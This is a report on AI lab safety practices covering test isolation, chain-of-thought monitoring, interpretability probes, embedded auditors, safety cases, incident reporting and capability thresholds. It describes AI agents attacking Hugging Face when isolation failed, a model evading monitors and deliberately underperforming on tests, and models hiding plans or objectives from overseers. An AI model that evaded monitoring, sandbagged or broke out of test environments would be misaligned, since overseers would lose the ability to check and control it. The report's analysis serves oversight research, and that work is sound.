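A gap in a lab's isolation probably did little damage when models were too weak to use it. The lab could have made the same mistakes for years without an incident and concluded that its isolation worked, when it was relying on the models' lack of skill. That protection disappears as models improve, even if staff are no more careless than before.

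Isolation can also create risks that offset its benefits. People who trust it may do without other protections, as in Sagan's examples of overcompensation. OpenAI has said that its system for monitoring agents' reasoning would probably have caught the Hugging Face attack, but the system was not running at the time (Davies and Bearman, 2026, *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*). Testers may also tell a model that everything it can reach is part of the exercise. If the isolation then fails, the model may treat a real company's server as a practice target.

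OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, a model released that September, lists stricter isolation and universal monitoring among its new internal protections. Stricter isolation strengthens the design, and monitoring should help with the fourth link. Evidence about the second and third links would have to come from how staff prepare actual tests.

A lab could get such evidence by planting mistakes. Before each test, a program would automatically try to contact a harmless address that the lab owns, and the test would start only if the attempt failed. Occasionally, an engineer would leave a deliberate gap in a dummy environment with no model inside, without telling the staff who prepare tests. If the staff and the program found 19 of 20 planted gaps, the lab would have a rough estimate of how often it misses a real one.

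### Reading a model's written reasoning

Many current models write out their reasoning, known as a chain of thought, before they act or answer. A person or another model can check it for signs of trouble, such as a plan to cheat on a test. This should work because a model can do only a limited amount of computation between tokens. On a hard problem it has to write down intermediate steps, and a monitor may spot a harmful plan among them before the model carries it out.

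Davies and Bearman divide this argument into five conditions. The table lists them with some of the evidence they collected, along with OpenAI's own findings.

| Condition | Evidence for it | Evidence against it | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model needs written reasoning for complex tasks | Frontier reasoning models still write their reasoning as text | Astra can do many more tasks without it than earlier models could | Arguable |
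| People can read the text | Google DeepMind describes Gemini 4 Argon's reasoning as legible | OpenAI added plain-language versions of some agents' reasoning to an incident report | Provisionally established |
| The text reflects the model's actual reasoning | Anthropic's scores are improving in its more powerful models | Astra's text is less faithful in some situations | Arguable |
| The monitor catches harmful behaviour | OpenAI expects that its monitor would have caught the Hugging Face agents | Astra can sometimes evade monitors when testers instruct it to | Arguable |
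| The text reveals more than the model's actions do | All three companies publish comparisons | The companies' methods differ too much to compare the results | Arguable |

The third condition can fail in several ways. A model may settle on an answer first and then write a plausible justification for it. It may need to write to reason, but write words that do not describe the reasoning. It may also hide information in its choice of words. Davies and Bearman found that no single test detects all these problems and that none of the three companies reports a full set of tests.

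OpenAI disclosed in September 2026 that Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra was less likely to include incriminating information in its reasoning and better able to control what it wrote. When testers pushed it to avoid detection, it could deliberately do badly on tests without being caught. OpenAI found no sign that Astra hid messages in ordinary-looking text. The company stressed that most of these findings came from tests in which it had told Astra to evade monitoring.

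The trend extends beyond one company. Davies and Bearman report that Anthropic has raised similar concerns about its most powerful models, and that Google DeepMind found Argon harder to monitor than its earlier models. After accounting for length, however, Google DeepMind did not find Argon any better than Gemini 3.1 Pro at controlling its reasoning.

A link in a mechanism can therefore hold for one generation of models and weaken in the next. Researchers had expected that this might happen. Gizmodo's *OpenAI says humans need to be able to monitor how AI thinks* mentions a 2025 paper, co-written by several OpenAI researchers, that called written reasoning a valuable but "fragile" way of watching AI agents. After Astra's release, the LessWrong essay *Astra is hard to monitor* predicted that within a year the method would very probably no longer do what companies now use it for.

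A design change may be part of the cause. News reports said that Astra uses a looped transformer, which passes information through some of the same layers repeatedly and so can reason more without writing. Davies and Bearman note that OpenAI has not categorically confirmed this. According to Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new, more efficient AI architecture* (2026), several safety experts worried less about Astra itself than about other companies copying the design and taking it further, until nobody could follow a model's reasoning at all. That would break the first condition, on which the other four depend.

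Weaker monitoring also makes other safety results harder to interpret. OpenAI reports that, in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal programming tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misaligned behaviour as Sol. Astra may have behaved better, or the monitor may have caught a smaller share of its misbehaviour. For example, if both models misbehaved in 10 of every 1,000 tasks, and the monitor caught 80% of Sol's cases and 40% of Astra's, it would raise 8 flags for Sol and 4 for Astra. The number of flags alone can't show which explanation is right, but OpenAI's other alignment tests also favoured Astra, so its behaviour may well have improved.

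The best-known offsetting pathway comes from using the monitor in training. If developers penalise a model whenever its reasoning contains a bad plan, it may learn to carry out the plan without writing it down. The penalty then removes the warning signs but not the danger, much as the heart drugs removed extra beats without saving lives.

Davies and Bearman's five conditions also leave out the requirement that somebody switch the monitor on, a link that failed in July. They say that whether a monitor covers all the relevant activity is outside the scope of their work, but mention that outside testers have found gaps in coverage. A lab can easily check that its monitors are on by comparing its list of running agents with its list of monitored ones.

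The first and third conditions are now the most doubtful. A lab could test the first by giving each new model difficult, simulated sabotage tasks, with and without room to write out its reasoning. If the model can do the tasks only when it writes, then some of the reasoning it needs happens in the text, where a monitor can read it.

The lab could then measure how much the written reasoning helps. Suppose a monitor that sees only actions catches 60 of 100 planted cases for either model. When it also reads the reasoning, it catches 90 of the older model's cases and 65 of the newer one's. Reading the reasoning caught 30 more cases with the older model, but catches only 5 more with the newer one. A lab that reported only the 65 would not see that this safeguard now barely helps.

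Davies and Bearman want companies to publish measurements for every condition and to let qualified outsiders read the raw reasoning. Each of the five measurements they propose has been reported by at least one developer, so the plan is feasible. They also hope publicity will discourage companies from letting monitoring decline, but they acknowledge that OpenAI released Astra despite disclosing the problem.

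### Looking inside the model

A model produces its written reasoning, so it might control that reasoning as it controls its answers. OpenAI concluded from the Astra results that researchers need ways of checking a model beyond reading its chain of thought. Seth and Sankarapu (2026) go further in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, arguing that behavioural tests, however good, cannot establish some of the claims that new laws and standards rely on, such as the claim that a model has no hidden objectives.

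They reason that a model that hides an objective throughout a test leaves the same record as a model that never had one. If both would certainly pass, passing is no evidence either way. They accept that behavioural tests work well for other questions, including whether a model has a certain ability or treats groups of people differently. But when someone uses the tests to show that something is absent, a clean record leads to what Rae and Alexander called probative blindness, unless evaluators know how often the tests would reveal a hidden objective.

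Seth and Sankarapu compared 21 laws, standards and voluntary frameworks with the access outside evaluators usually have, and called the difference the audit gap. For example, California's Senate Bill 53 requires assessments of catastrophic risk that they think would need evidence from inside the model, but evaluators mostly see only its behaviour. They admit that the comparison is partly a matter of judgment, and they checked only four of the 21 documents against the original text.

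They propose three kinds of evidence from inside a model:

- a linear probe, which is a simple statistical test of whether the model's internal activity contains a certain signal, such as one for deception
- activation patching, in which researchers change part of that activity and see whether the behaviour changes
- a comparison of the model before and after safety training, to see whether the training produced the supposed mechanism

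These correspond to some of the conditions for strong mechanistic reasoning in medicine. Patching, for instance, resembles blocking a biological pathway to see whether the effect disappears.

Early results are promising. In a blind exercise, teams with interpretability tools were better at uncovering a model's hidden objective than a team that had no access to the model's data. In another study, probes caught 95% to 99% of deceptive responses while wrongly flagging 1% of honest ones. Even this error rate could be a problem in ordinary use. If one response in 1,000 is deceptive and the probe catches 97% of them, the share of flags that are correct is

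0.00097 ÷ (0.00097 + 0.00999) ≈ 9%

so about ten of every eleven flags would be false alarms. A lab could still use the probe to choose which responses to examine more closely.

Some critics argue that better behavioural tests and safety cases should be enough, as they are for aircraft and medical devices. Seth and Sankarapu reply that engineers understand fairly well how an aircraft can fail, and that physics limits the conditions it will meet. Others object that interpretability is too immature. Seth and Sankarapu respond that they are proposing a voluntary pilot, with thresholds fixed in advance and the results published even if they are bad. By their own account, though, only parts of the proposal are practical today, on models of 7 to 70 billion parameters. Running the full set of tests on the largest models is not yet feasible.

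The objection they take most seriously is that evidence from inside a model could also give false reassurance. A probe might give consistent results while detecting something irrelevant to safety. They therefore require all three kinds of evidence to agree. This helps if the methods fail independently, but evaluators in the pilot would run the company's own code on the company's own model, so one mistake could affect all three. Knight and Leveson's programmers made related errors even though they worked separately.

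Another objection is that evaluators mainly need more access. Seth and Sankarapu agree that access matters, but say the access that companies now grant mostly yields more behavioural evidence. A final group of critics would rather limit what a model can do, so that it stays safe even if it has a hidden objective. Seth and Sankarapu think labs need both approaches, because limits protect people only while they work. The test-isolation incidents support this point, but also show that a lab could reduce its risk now, before interpretability matures, by checking its limits more carefully.

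Seth and Sankarapu say they would revise their view if, within two or three years, evaluators routinely caught hidden objectives before release without looking inside models. They would also revise it if a pilot found that internal evidence was no better than good behavioural tests at exposing a sophisticated, misaligned model. If the pilot cannot produce reliable results, they want governments to ask companies to prove less, instead of accepting weaker proof of the same claims.

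## Organisational practices at AI labs, link by link

A lab can test a filter by running the same model with and without it, but it has no such comparison for an organisational practice such as outside auditing. The nearest outcome data for these practices therefore come from factories, hospitals and aircraft, and applying them to a lab is extrapolation. Outside auditing, safety cases, incident reporting and capability thresholds are among the practices people most often propose for labs. All four produce information about danger, which prevents harm only if somebody with enough authority acts on it.

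### Outside auditors and embedded evaluators

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that outsiders with deep access to confidential information should verify labs' claims about safety and security. Their audits would cover the whole company, including models that only its staff use. An embedded evaluator is an outsider who does such work inside the company, ideally with about as much access as an employee.

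An audit prevents harm only if the company shows the auditors the relevant evidence, the auditors recognise a problem in it and report it honestly, and somebody makes the company fix it. Brundage and colleagues describe four levels of assurance that an audit can give. At the lowest level, which they consider the best of current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. At the highest, auditors could rule out any serious deception. The top two levels are not yet feasible, so Brundage and colleagues recommend the second-lowest as a near-term goal for the most advanced labs.

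The best evidence about honest reporting comes from a trial of pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, Gujarat has required certain plants to submit a yearly audit, and each plant chose and paid its own auditor. In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) tested a different system over two years, randomly assigning 233 plants to it and leaving 240 on the old one.

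| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the auditor | The plant | Chance |
| Who paid | The plant, about 24,000 rupees | A central pool, 45,000 rupees |
| Checks on the auditor | None | Engineers repeated 20% of readings without warning |
| Reward for accuracy | None | Higher pay for accurate reports in the second year |

A full audit cost about 40,000 rupees to carry out, so many auditors under the old system probably never took all the readings. They reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulate matter, when the true figure was 59%, so at least 88% of violators passed. Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report a reading as within the limit. Some auditors worked under both systems at once and were more accurate at the plants in the new one, so the improvement did not come from hiring better auditors.

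Pollution fell too, by 28% according to a later summary by Duflo and colleagues, and the state adopted the new system in January 2015. The fall in pollution was much smaller than the fall in false reports. Water pollution fell by 0.30 standard deviations and air pollution by only 0.05, and the dirtiest plants made the largest cuts. The regulator gave priority to water and kept its harshest penalties for the worst violators. In the year before the study, it had cut off water or electricity to almost 10% of plants. Plants seem to have responded to honest reports mainly when they had reason to fear them.

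Duflo and colleagues introduced all four changes together, so they cannot tell which ones were necessary. They also warn that the results may not apply in other sectors.

In *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2018) doubled the inspection rate at some plants, choosing the extra visits at random, and compliance rose only slightly. They suspect that the random visits went to the wrong plants. When the regulator chose where to go, it visited half the plants less than once a year and those it expected to be dirtiest up to ten times a year. In their simulations, visits chosen by the regulator reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random visits.

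Random inspections did more good in California. Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012), in *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss*, found that injuries fell by 9.4% relative to similar workplaces (95% confidence interval 2.1% to 17.7%) and the cost of injuries fell by 26% (8.3% to 51.3%). The Department of Labor's review of the study, *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss*, rates its causal evidence as moderate. The researchers did not know which companies had been in the pool for random selection, so they built the comparison group by matching. Injury trends in the two groups were similar before the inspections, which makes a large bias less likely.

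In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to bring in embedded evaluators with employee-like access, and Sam Altman promised the same for OpenAI. The first evaluator Anthropic named was the consulting firm Accenture. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* (2026), Anthropic pays Accenture directly and already ran a joint business group with it, although a group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the lab.

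On 15 October Anthropic announced a stronger arrangement with METR, under which six METR employees now have desks at Anthropic and roughly the same access as its own risk teams. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic cannot veto what they publish. Anthropic can require redactions only in narrow categories fixed beforehand, and METR can say publicly if it thinks the redactions are excessive. METR is so far the only evaluator with this much freedom. Anthropic has three tiers of outside evaluator, and those in the lowest tier need its permission to publish, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*.

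OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a narrower project than the survey METR had proposed. Six people from Apollo Research will spend four months examining whether models try to undermine the controls on them, according to Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's alignment tests. Goodfire will study models' internals during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

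Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI in many cases approves each member of the teams and chooses which employees they may question. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the agreements but notes that none of the four projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. He also quotes three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently fired, who say the terms make it easy for the company to hide things. The terms do, however, bar OpenAI from removing a finding from Apollo's reports simply because it is unfavourable, and they let Apollo explain how any redactions limit its conclusions.

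The Gujarat evidence only partly supports these arrangements. They improve access and freedom to publish, whereas the trial changed who chose, paid and checked the auditors. Each lab still chooses its own evaluators, and neither has announced that anyone will repeat a random sample of the evaluators' work. METR accepts no payment for such work, according to its *Featured Research*, so it is less exposed to commercial pressure than Gujarat's auditors were, but it depends on the labs for access.

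Auditors at a lab also have a harder job than a chemist measuring particulates, who can use a standard instrument and compare the reading with a legal limit. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Alex Mallen of Redwood Research says of AI test results that it is "very difficult to make sure that these results actually tell us much" outside the test setting. The three people who investigated OpenAI's agents after the Hugging Face attack had six days on site and far too much material to read, so they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents. Mother Jones reports that one investigator described the agents' output as often wrong, overconfident or missing key details.

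Outsiders still find real problems. METR's *Updates* list two attempts to defeat labs' systems for monitoring their agents, at Anthropic in March 2026 and at OpenAI in October. Each took three weeks and uncovered several new weaknesses. In May, METR (2026) judged that Anthropic's report on the risks of automated AI research did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because the report relied on a staff survey that METR considered weak evidence.

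The doubtful link is the one from a finding to a lab's response. Casper and colleagues found no specific public response to most of the significant findings they reviewed. The White House accord, in which six companies promised to work with outside auditors, is voluntary and gives no regulator the power to cut off a lab's electricity.

A lab could test the earlier links by planting 20 known faults in its logs and training records, then giving one team the access OpenAI offers and another team an employee's access, for six weeks each. Suppose the first team finds 6 and the second finds 14. That would show that restricted access keeps reviewers from finding many faults. If both find 14, the critics' objection to restricted access is weaker. To test the last link, the lab could record how long it takes to repair each real fault the teams find, and a different team could return without warning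 to check a random fifth of the repairs, as the engineers in Gujarat did.

### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Britain's nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965, and many other industries have since adopted them. In September 2026 OpenAI proposed requiring safety cases before training runs could continue.

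Writing the safety argument is supposed to make engineers notice dangers they would otherwise have missed. Reviewers then have to tell a sound argument from a flawed one, and managers have to change or stop the project when the argument fails. But a well-written document can offset these benefits by making managers more confident in a system that is still dangerous.

In September 2006 a Nimrod, a British military aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. Fuel had probably leaked onto a very hot pipe. Charles Haddon-Cave's official inquiry, the *Nimrod Review* (2009), found that the aircraft's safety case, finished the year before the crash, should have identified the danger. The contractor had left about 40% of the hazards open and another 30% unclassified. Because the aircraft had flown for some thirty years, the people responsible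 assumed it was safe and treated the safety case as paperwork to confirm that.

One crash cannot show how often safety cases fail. In 2017 Rinehart, Knight and Rowanhill published a broader NASA-funded study, *Understanding What It Means for Assurance Cases to "Work"*. An assurance case is a safety case that may also cover other properties, such as security. They reviewed more than 50 sources, interviewed nearly a dozen practitioners, and sorted the results into seven claimed benefits. For each benefit, they set out the supposed mechanism and the evidence for and against it. The study explains well how safety cases might help, but interviews and case histories cannot show whether projects with a safety case have fewer accidents than similar projects without one.

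The safety cases that AI labs write may not be the same practice that other industries use. Feakins and colleagues argue that in aviation or nuclear power, engineers build a safety case from the start of design and maintain it until they retire the system. An aircraft engine counts as safe because of decisions made throughout its development, and tests are only part of the argument. Most published safety cases for frontier AI concern the model's release, and argue that the model is safe because testers could not find a problem. The justification for using safety cases is that they have worked in other industries, and Feakins and colleagues point out that this justification fails if the methods that worked there have been left out.

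OpenAI's proposal would at least move the argument earlier, into training. But a document written halfway through training can still be a list of tests the model has passed.

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research has a more basic objection. He thinks safety cases make people reason worse, and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence instead. Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case is a way of collecting evidence about risks throughout development. This describes safety cases at their best, but the Nimrod's contractor would also have described its own safety case this way.

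Stating one's confidence in the conclusion might help. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, worked through an argument that a model cannot help with cyberattacks. They found it hard to quantify their confidence, but trying to do so could improve the argument. This is some evidence that drafting makes people notice gaps, though they were researchers with no product to release.

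An experiment could compare Greenblatt's approach with the usual one. A lab would take the evidence about a real model, plant ten flaws in it, such as a test run on the wrong version, and recruit reviewers from outside the project. Half of them, chosen at random, would get the evidence arranged as a safety case, and the other half would get the same evidence with no argument attached. If reviewers find 50% of the flaws without the argument, the number of judgments needed in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 70% is

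7.84 × (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.3) ÷ 0.2² ≈ 90

or nine reviewers judging ten flaws each. One reviewer's judgments are related to one another, so fifteen or twenty per group would be safer. If the reviewers with the safety case found fewer flaws, the argument would be persuading them instead of informing them. The experiment would leave out the first benefit of a safety case, that writing it changes the design. To look for that, the lab could count the design changes that engineers make because of a draft.

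### Incident reporting

In December 1974 an airliner approaching Washington hit a mountain after its crew misunderstood their instructions and descended too early, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, another airline's crew had misunderstood the same instructions in the same place and narrowly avoided hitting the ground. That airline had warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach the crew that crashed. In 1976 the United States set up the Aviation Safety Reporting System to pass on such warnings.

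For a reporting system to prevent an accident, somebody has to notice a near miss and be willing to report it. An analyst then has to recognise what it means, and somebody has to change the equipment or procedure wherever the same thing could happen. The American system mainly addresses people's willingness to report. NASA runs it, so reports do not go to the agency that punishes pilots. Staff remove names, and a pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid a penalty.

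No study compares accident rates with and without the system, and flying became safer over the same decades for many other reasons. NASA also warns against using the number of reports to estimate how common a problem is, because nobody knows what share of incidents people report.

Hospitals copied the idea with less success. Carl Macrae, who had studied how airlines investigate incidents, argued in *The problem with incident reporting* (2016) that health services had adopted the practice of collecting reports but neglected to learn from them. By the late 2010s, England's national system was receiving about two million reports a year, far more than anyone could investigate. Macrae wanted health services to collect fewer reports and investigate the important ones more.

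Voluntary reporting in hospitals also misses most of the harm. In 2011 David Classen and colleagues searched the records of 795 patients at three American hospitals and found 393 cases in which care had harmed a patient. The hospitals' voluntary reporting systems had recorded four of them. A fall in reports could therefore mean that a hospital has become safer or that its staff are reporting less of the harm.

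AI developers now have legal duties to report incidents, mostly those involving severe harm. Under California's Senate Bill 53, large developers must report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if somebody is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The code of practice for the European Union's AI Act sets deadlines of 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm. OpenAI (2026) has published a governance framework explaining how it intends to meet both sets of rules. New York's law, which sets a 72-hour deadline, takes effect in January 2027.

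The Californian definition includes loss of control over a model, but only if it causes death or bodily injury. It also covers a model deceiving its developer to get round controls, if this shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. A model that breaks into another company's computers without injuring anyone may therefore fall outside the definition. The aviation industry learned a great deal from serious failures like this, in which nobody was hurt.

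Fear of punishment may be the largest difference. In November 2026 California sued OpenAI, and the state's attorney general called the Hugging Face attack one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. A court has yet to test these allegations. Holding a company responsible for real damage is reasonable, but it discourages reporting. Aviation separated the body that learns from reports from the one that punishes, and excluded accidents and crimes from the protection from punishment. A similar body for AI could collect near misses from every lab and share the lessons without names, although there are so few labs that it would often be easy to guess which one an incident came from.

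Labs have one advantage over hospitals, since computers already record most of what an AI agent does. A lab can use this to estimate how many incidents it misses. Suppose that in one month an automatic monitor flags 60 incidents, employees report 40, and 12 appear on both lists. Employees reported 12 of the monitor's 60, or 20%. If they report 20% of all incidents, the total is

40 ÷ 0.2 = 200

The two lists together contain 88 different incidents, so about 112 went unnoticed. The estimate assumes that the monitor and the employees find incidents independently. If both mostly find the obvious ones, the true total is higher.

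To test the rest of the chain, the lab could choose a few serious incidents each quarter, write down the change that should prevent each from happening again, and recreate the conditions three months later. If the same thing happens again, people have reported the incident without learning from it. It is harder to test whether companies learn from each other, but one lab could send the others an account of a misconfigured test environment, and each could count how many of its own environments have the same fault before and after reading it.

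### Capability thresholds

Most frontier safety policies contain if-then commitments, which are promises to apply certain safeguards if a model reaches a named capability. For such a promise to prevent harm, tests have to detect the capability before it can do damage, the results have to reach people who can act on them, those people have to keep the promise even when it is expensive, and the safeguards have to work.

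The tests have to allow for what testers miss. thezvi, in *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, argues that no team of testers can get as much out of a model as the internet will after release, so companies should set their thresholds lower than the level they fear. Suppose a capability doubles every six months, the company tests every three months, and users eventually get 1.5 times as much out of a model as the testers did. The capability can grow by a factor of 2^0.5 ≈ 1.41 between tests, so the alarm should go off at

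1 ÷ (1.41 × 1.5) ≈ 0.47

or just under half the dangerous level. (The numbers are invented, and few capabilities have a scale this simple.)

Hospitals have tested a similar practice, in which a medical emergency team comes to the bedside when a patient's pulse, breathing or other signs cross a fixed limit. In the MERIT trial, published in 2005, Ken Hillman and colleagues randomly assigned 23 Australian hospitals to introduce such a team or carry on as before. The combined rate of cardiac arrests, unexpected deaths and unplanned admissions to intensive care was 5.3 per 1,000 admissions with the teams and 5.9 without, a difference that chance could easily explain. Staff had called the team for only 30% of the patients who crossed a limit and later went to intensive care.

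Those nurses and doctors had no commercial reason to ignore the limits, but NASA's managers had a schedule to keep. In 1985, they responded to damaged shuttle seals by imposing a formal constraint that should have stopped further launches until somebody resolved the problem. They then waived it for every flight up to and including *Challenger*'s last.

In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause development whenever its safeguards were inadequate. Under the new policy it would not pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. There is a serious argument for this change, since a careful company that pauses alone may let less careful ones overtake it. But a pause would set a company back most when competition is close, so the promise no longer applies in the situation where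 it would have mattered most. This is a reason to lower earlier estimates of the chance that labs, not only Anthropic, will keep their promises.

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is a more favourable case, because tests gave the company a warning before release and it acted on it. In August 2026 OpenAI said it could not rule out that the model would reach the "Critical" level for cyberattacks, the highest in its framework, and it paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter controls. On 1 September it confirmed that Astra had reached that level. It began releasing the model two days later, but the public version refuses advanced hacking requests, and OpenAI said only a small group of testers would get the full capability.

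It is unclear how much of OpenAI's caution was due to the threshold. Its agents had attacked Hugging Face a few weeks before, which would have been reason enough for caution without any framework. The company also decided for itself that its safeguards were good enough to go ahead. The release began only 27 days after its first public warning, so outsiders had little time to disagree.

Peter Barnett and Lisa Thiergart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has long warned that advanced AI could cause human extinction, doubt the link that depends on tests. In *Declare and Justify* (2024), they argue that a reassuring test result relies on several assumptions. The testers must have thought of all the important ways a model could do harm, their tasks must be good stand-ins for those harms, and they must have drawn out the model's full ability. Barnett and Thiergart think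 developers cannot currently justify many of these assumptions. The researchers want regulators to halt development if a test shows danger or if the developer fails to justify the assumptions.

Holden Karnofsky defends thresholds in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). A company that commits early has a reason to prepare safeguards before it needs them, and it does not have to slow down for dangers that have not arrived. He expects the first commitments to be rough and thinks companies can improve them through experience. Waiting for a mature science of testing could leave companies with no plan when a dangerous capability appears.

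Barnett and Thiergart have the better argument about clean test results, which can rule out neither a missed capability nor a hidden objective. Karnofsky has a good argument against abandoning thresholds altogether, since a test that detects some dangerous capabilities is better than none if people do not read too much into it. His case is weaker on whether companies will keep their commitments. Experience was supposed to strengthen those commitments, but several companies have weakened theirs since 2023.

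Researchers can test detection directly. They have trained models to show a skill only when the prompt contains a password, and a lab could give such models to its testers without the password. If the testers recovered the hidden skill in 18 of 20 models, the lab could roughly estimate how often its tests would miss a skill that a model hides without being trained to. Such a model may be harder to catch, so the true miss rate could be higher.

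Drills are less useful for finding out whether a company will keep its promise, because managers will readily announce a pause when they know nothing is at stake. The record of real decisions is better evidence. Each company could publish the date on which any test first came close to a threshold, the date on which every promised safeguard was working, and what the model was doing in between. It could also publish every change to a threshold, along with the latest test results at the time, so readers can see whether the company moved a threshold just before a model would have crossed it.

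### The four practices compared

| Practice | Weakest link | Nearest data | Feasible test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside auditors and embedded evaluators | The company repairs what auditors find | Gujarat: 80% fewer false passes and 28% less pollution. California: 9.4% fewer injuries | Plant faults for teams with different access, then check a random fifth of repairs |
| Safety cases | Reviewers recognise a flawed argument, and managers stop the project | No comparison of outcomes. The Nimrod's safety case missed a fatal danger | Give reviewers the same flawed evidence with and without the argument |
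| Incident reporting | Someone changes the equipment or procedure everywhere it matters | No comparison of outcomes in aviation. Three hospitals' systems recorded 4 of 393 harms | Compare reports with automatic logs, then recreate past incidents |
| Capability thresholds | The company keeps its promise when doing so is expensive | MERIT: no clear benefit, and staff called the team for 30% of eligible patients who later needed intensive care | Hide skills in test models, and publish the dates of test results and safeguards |
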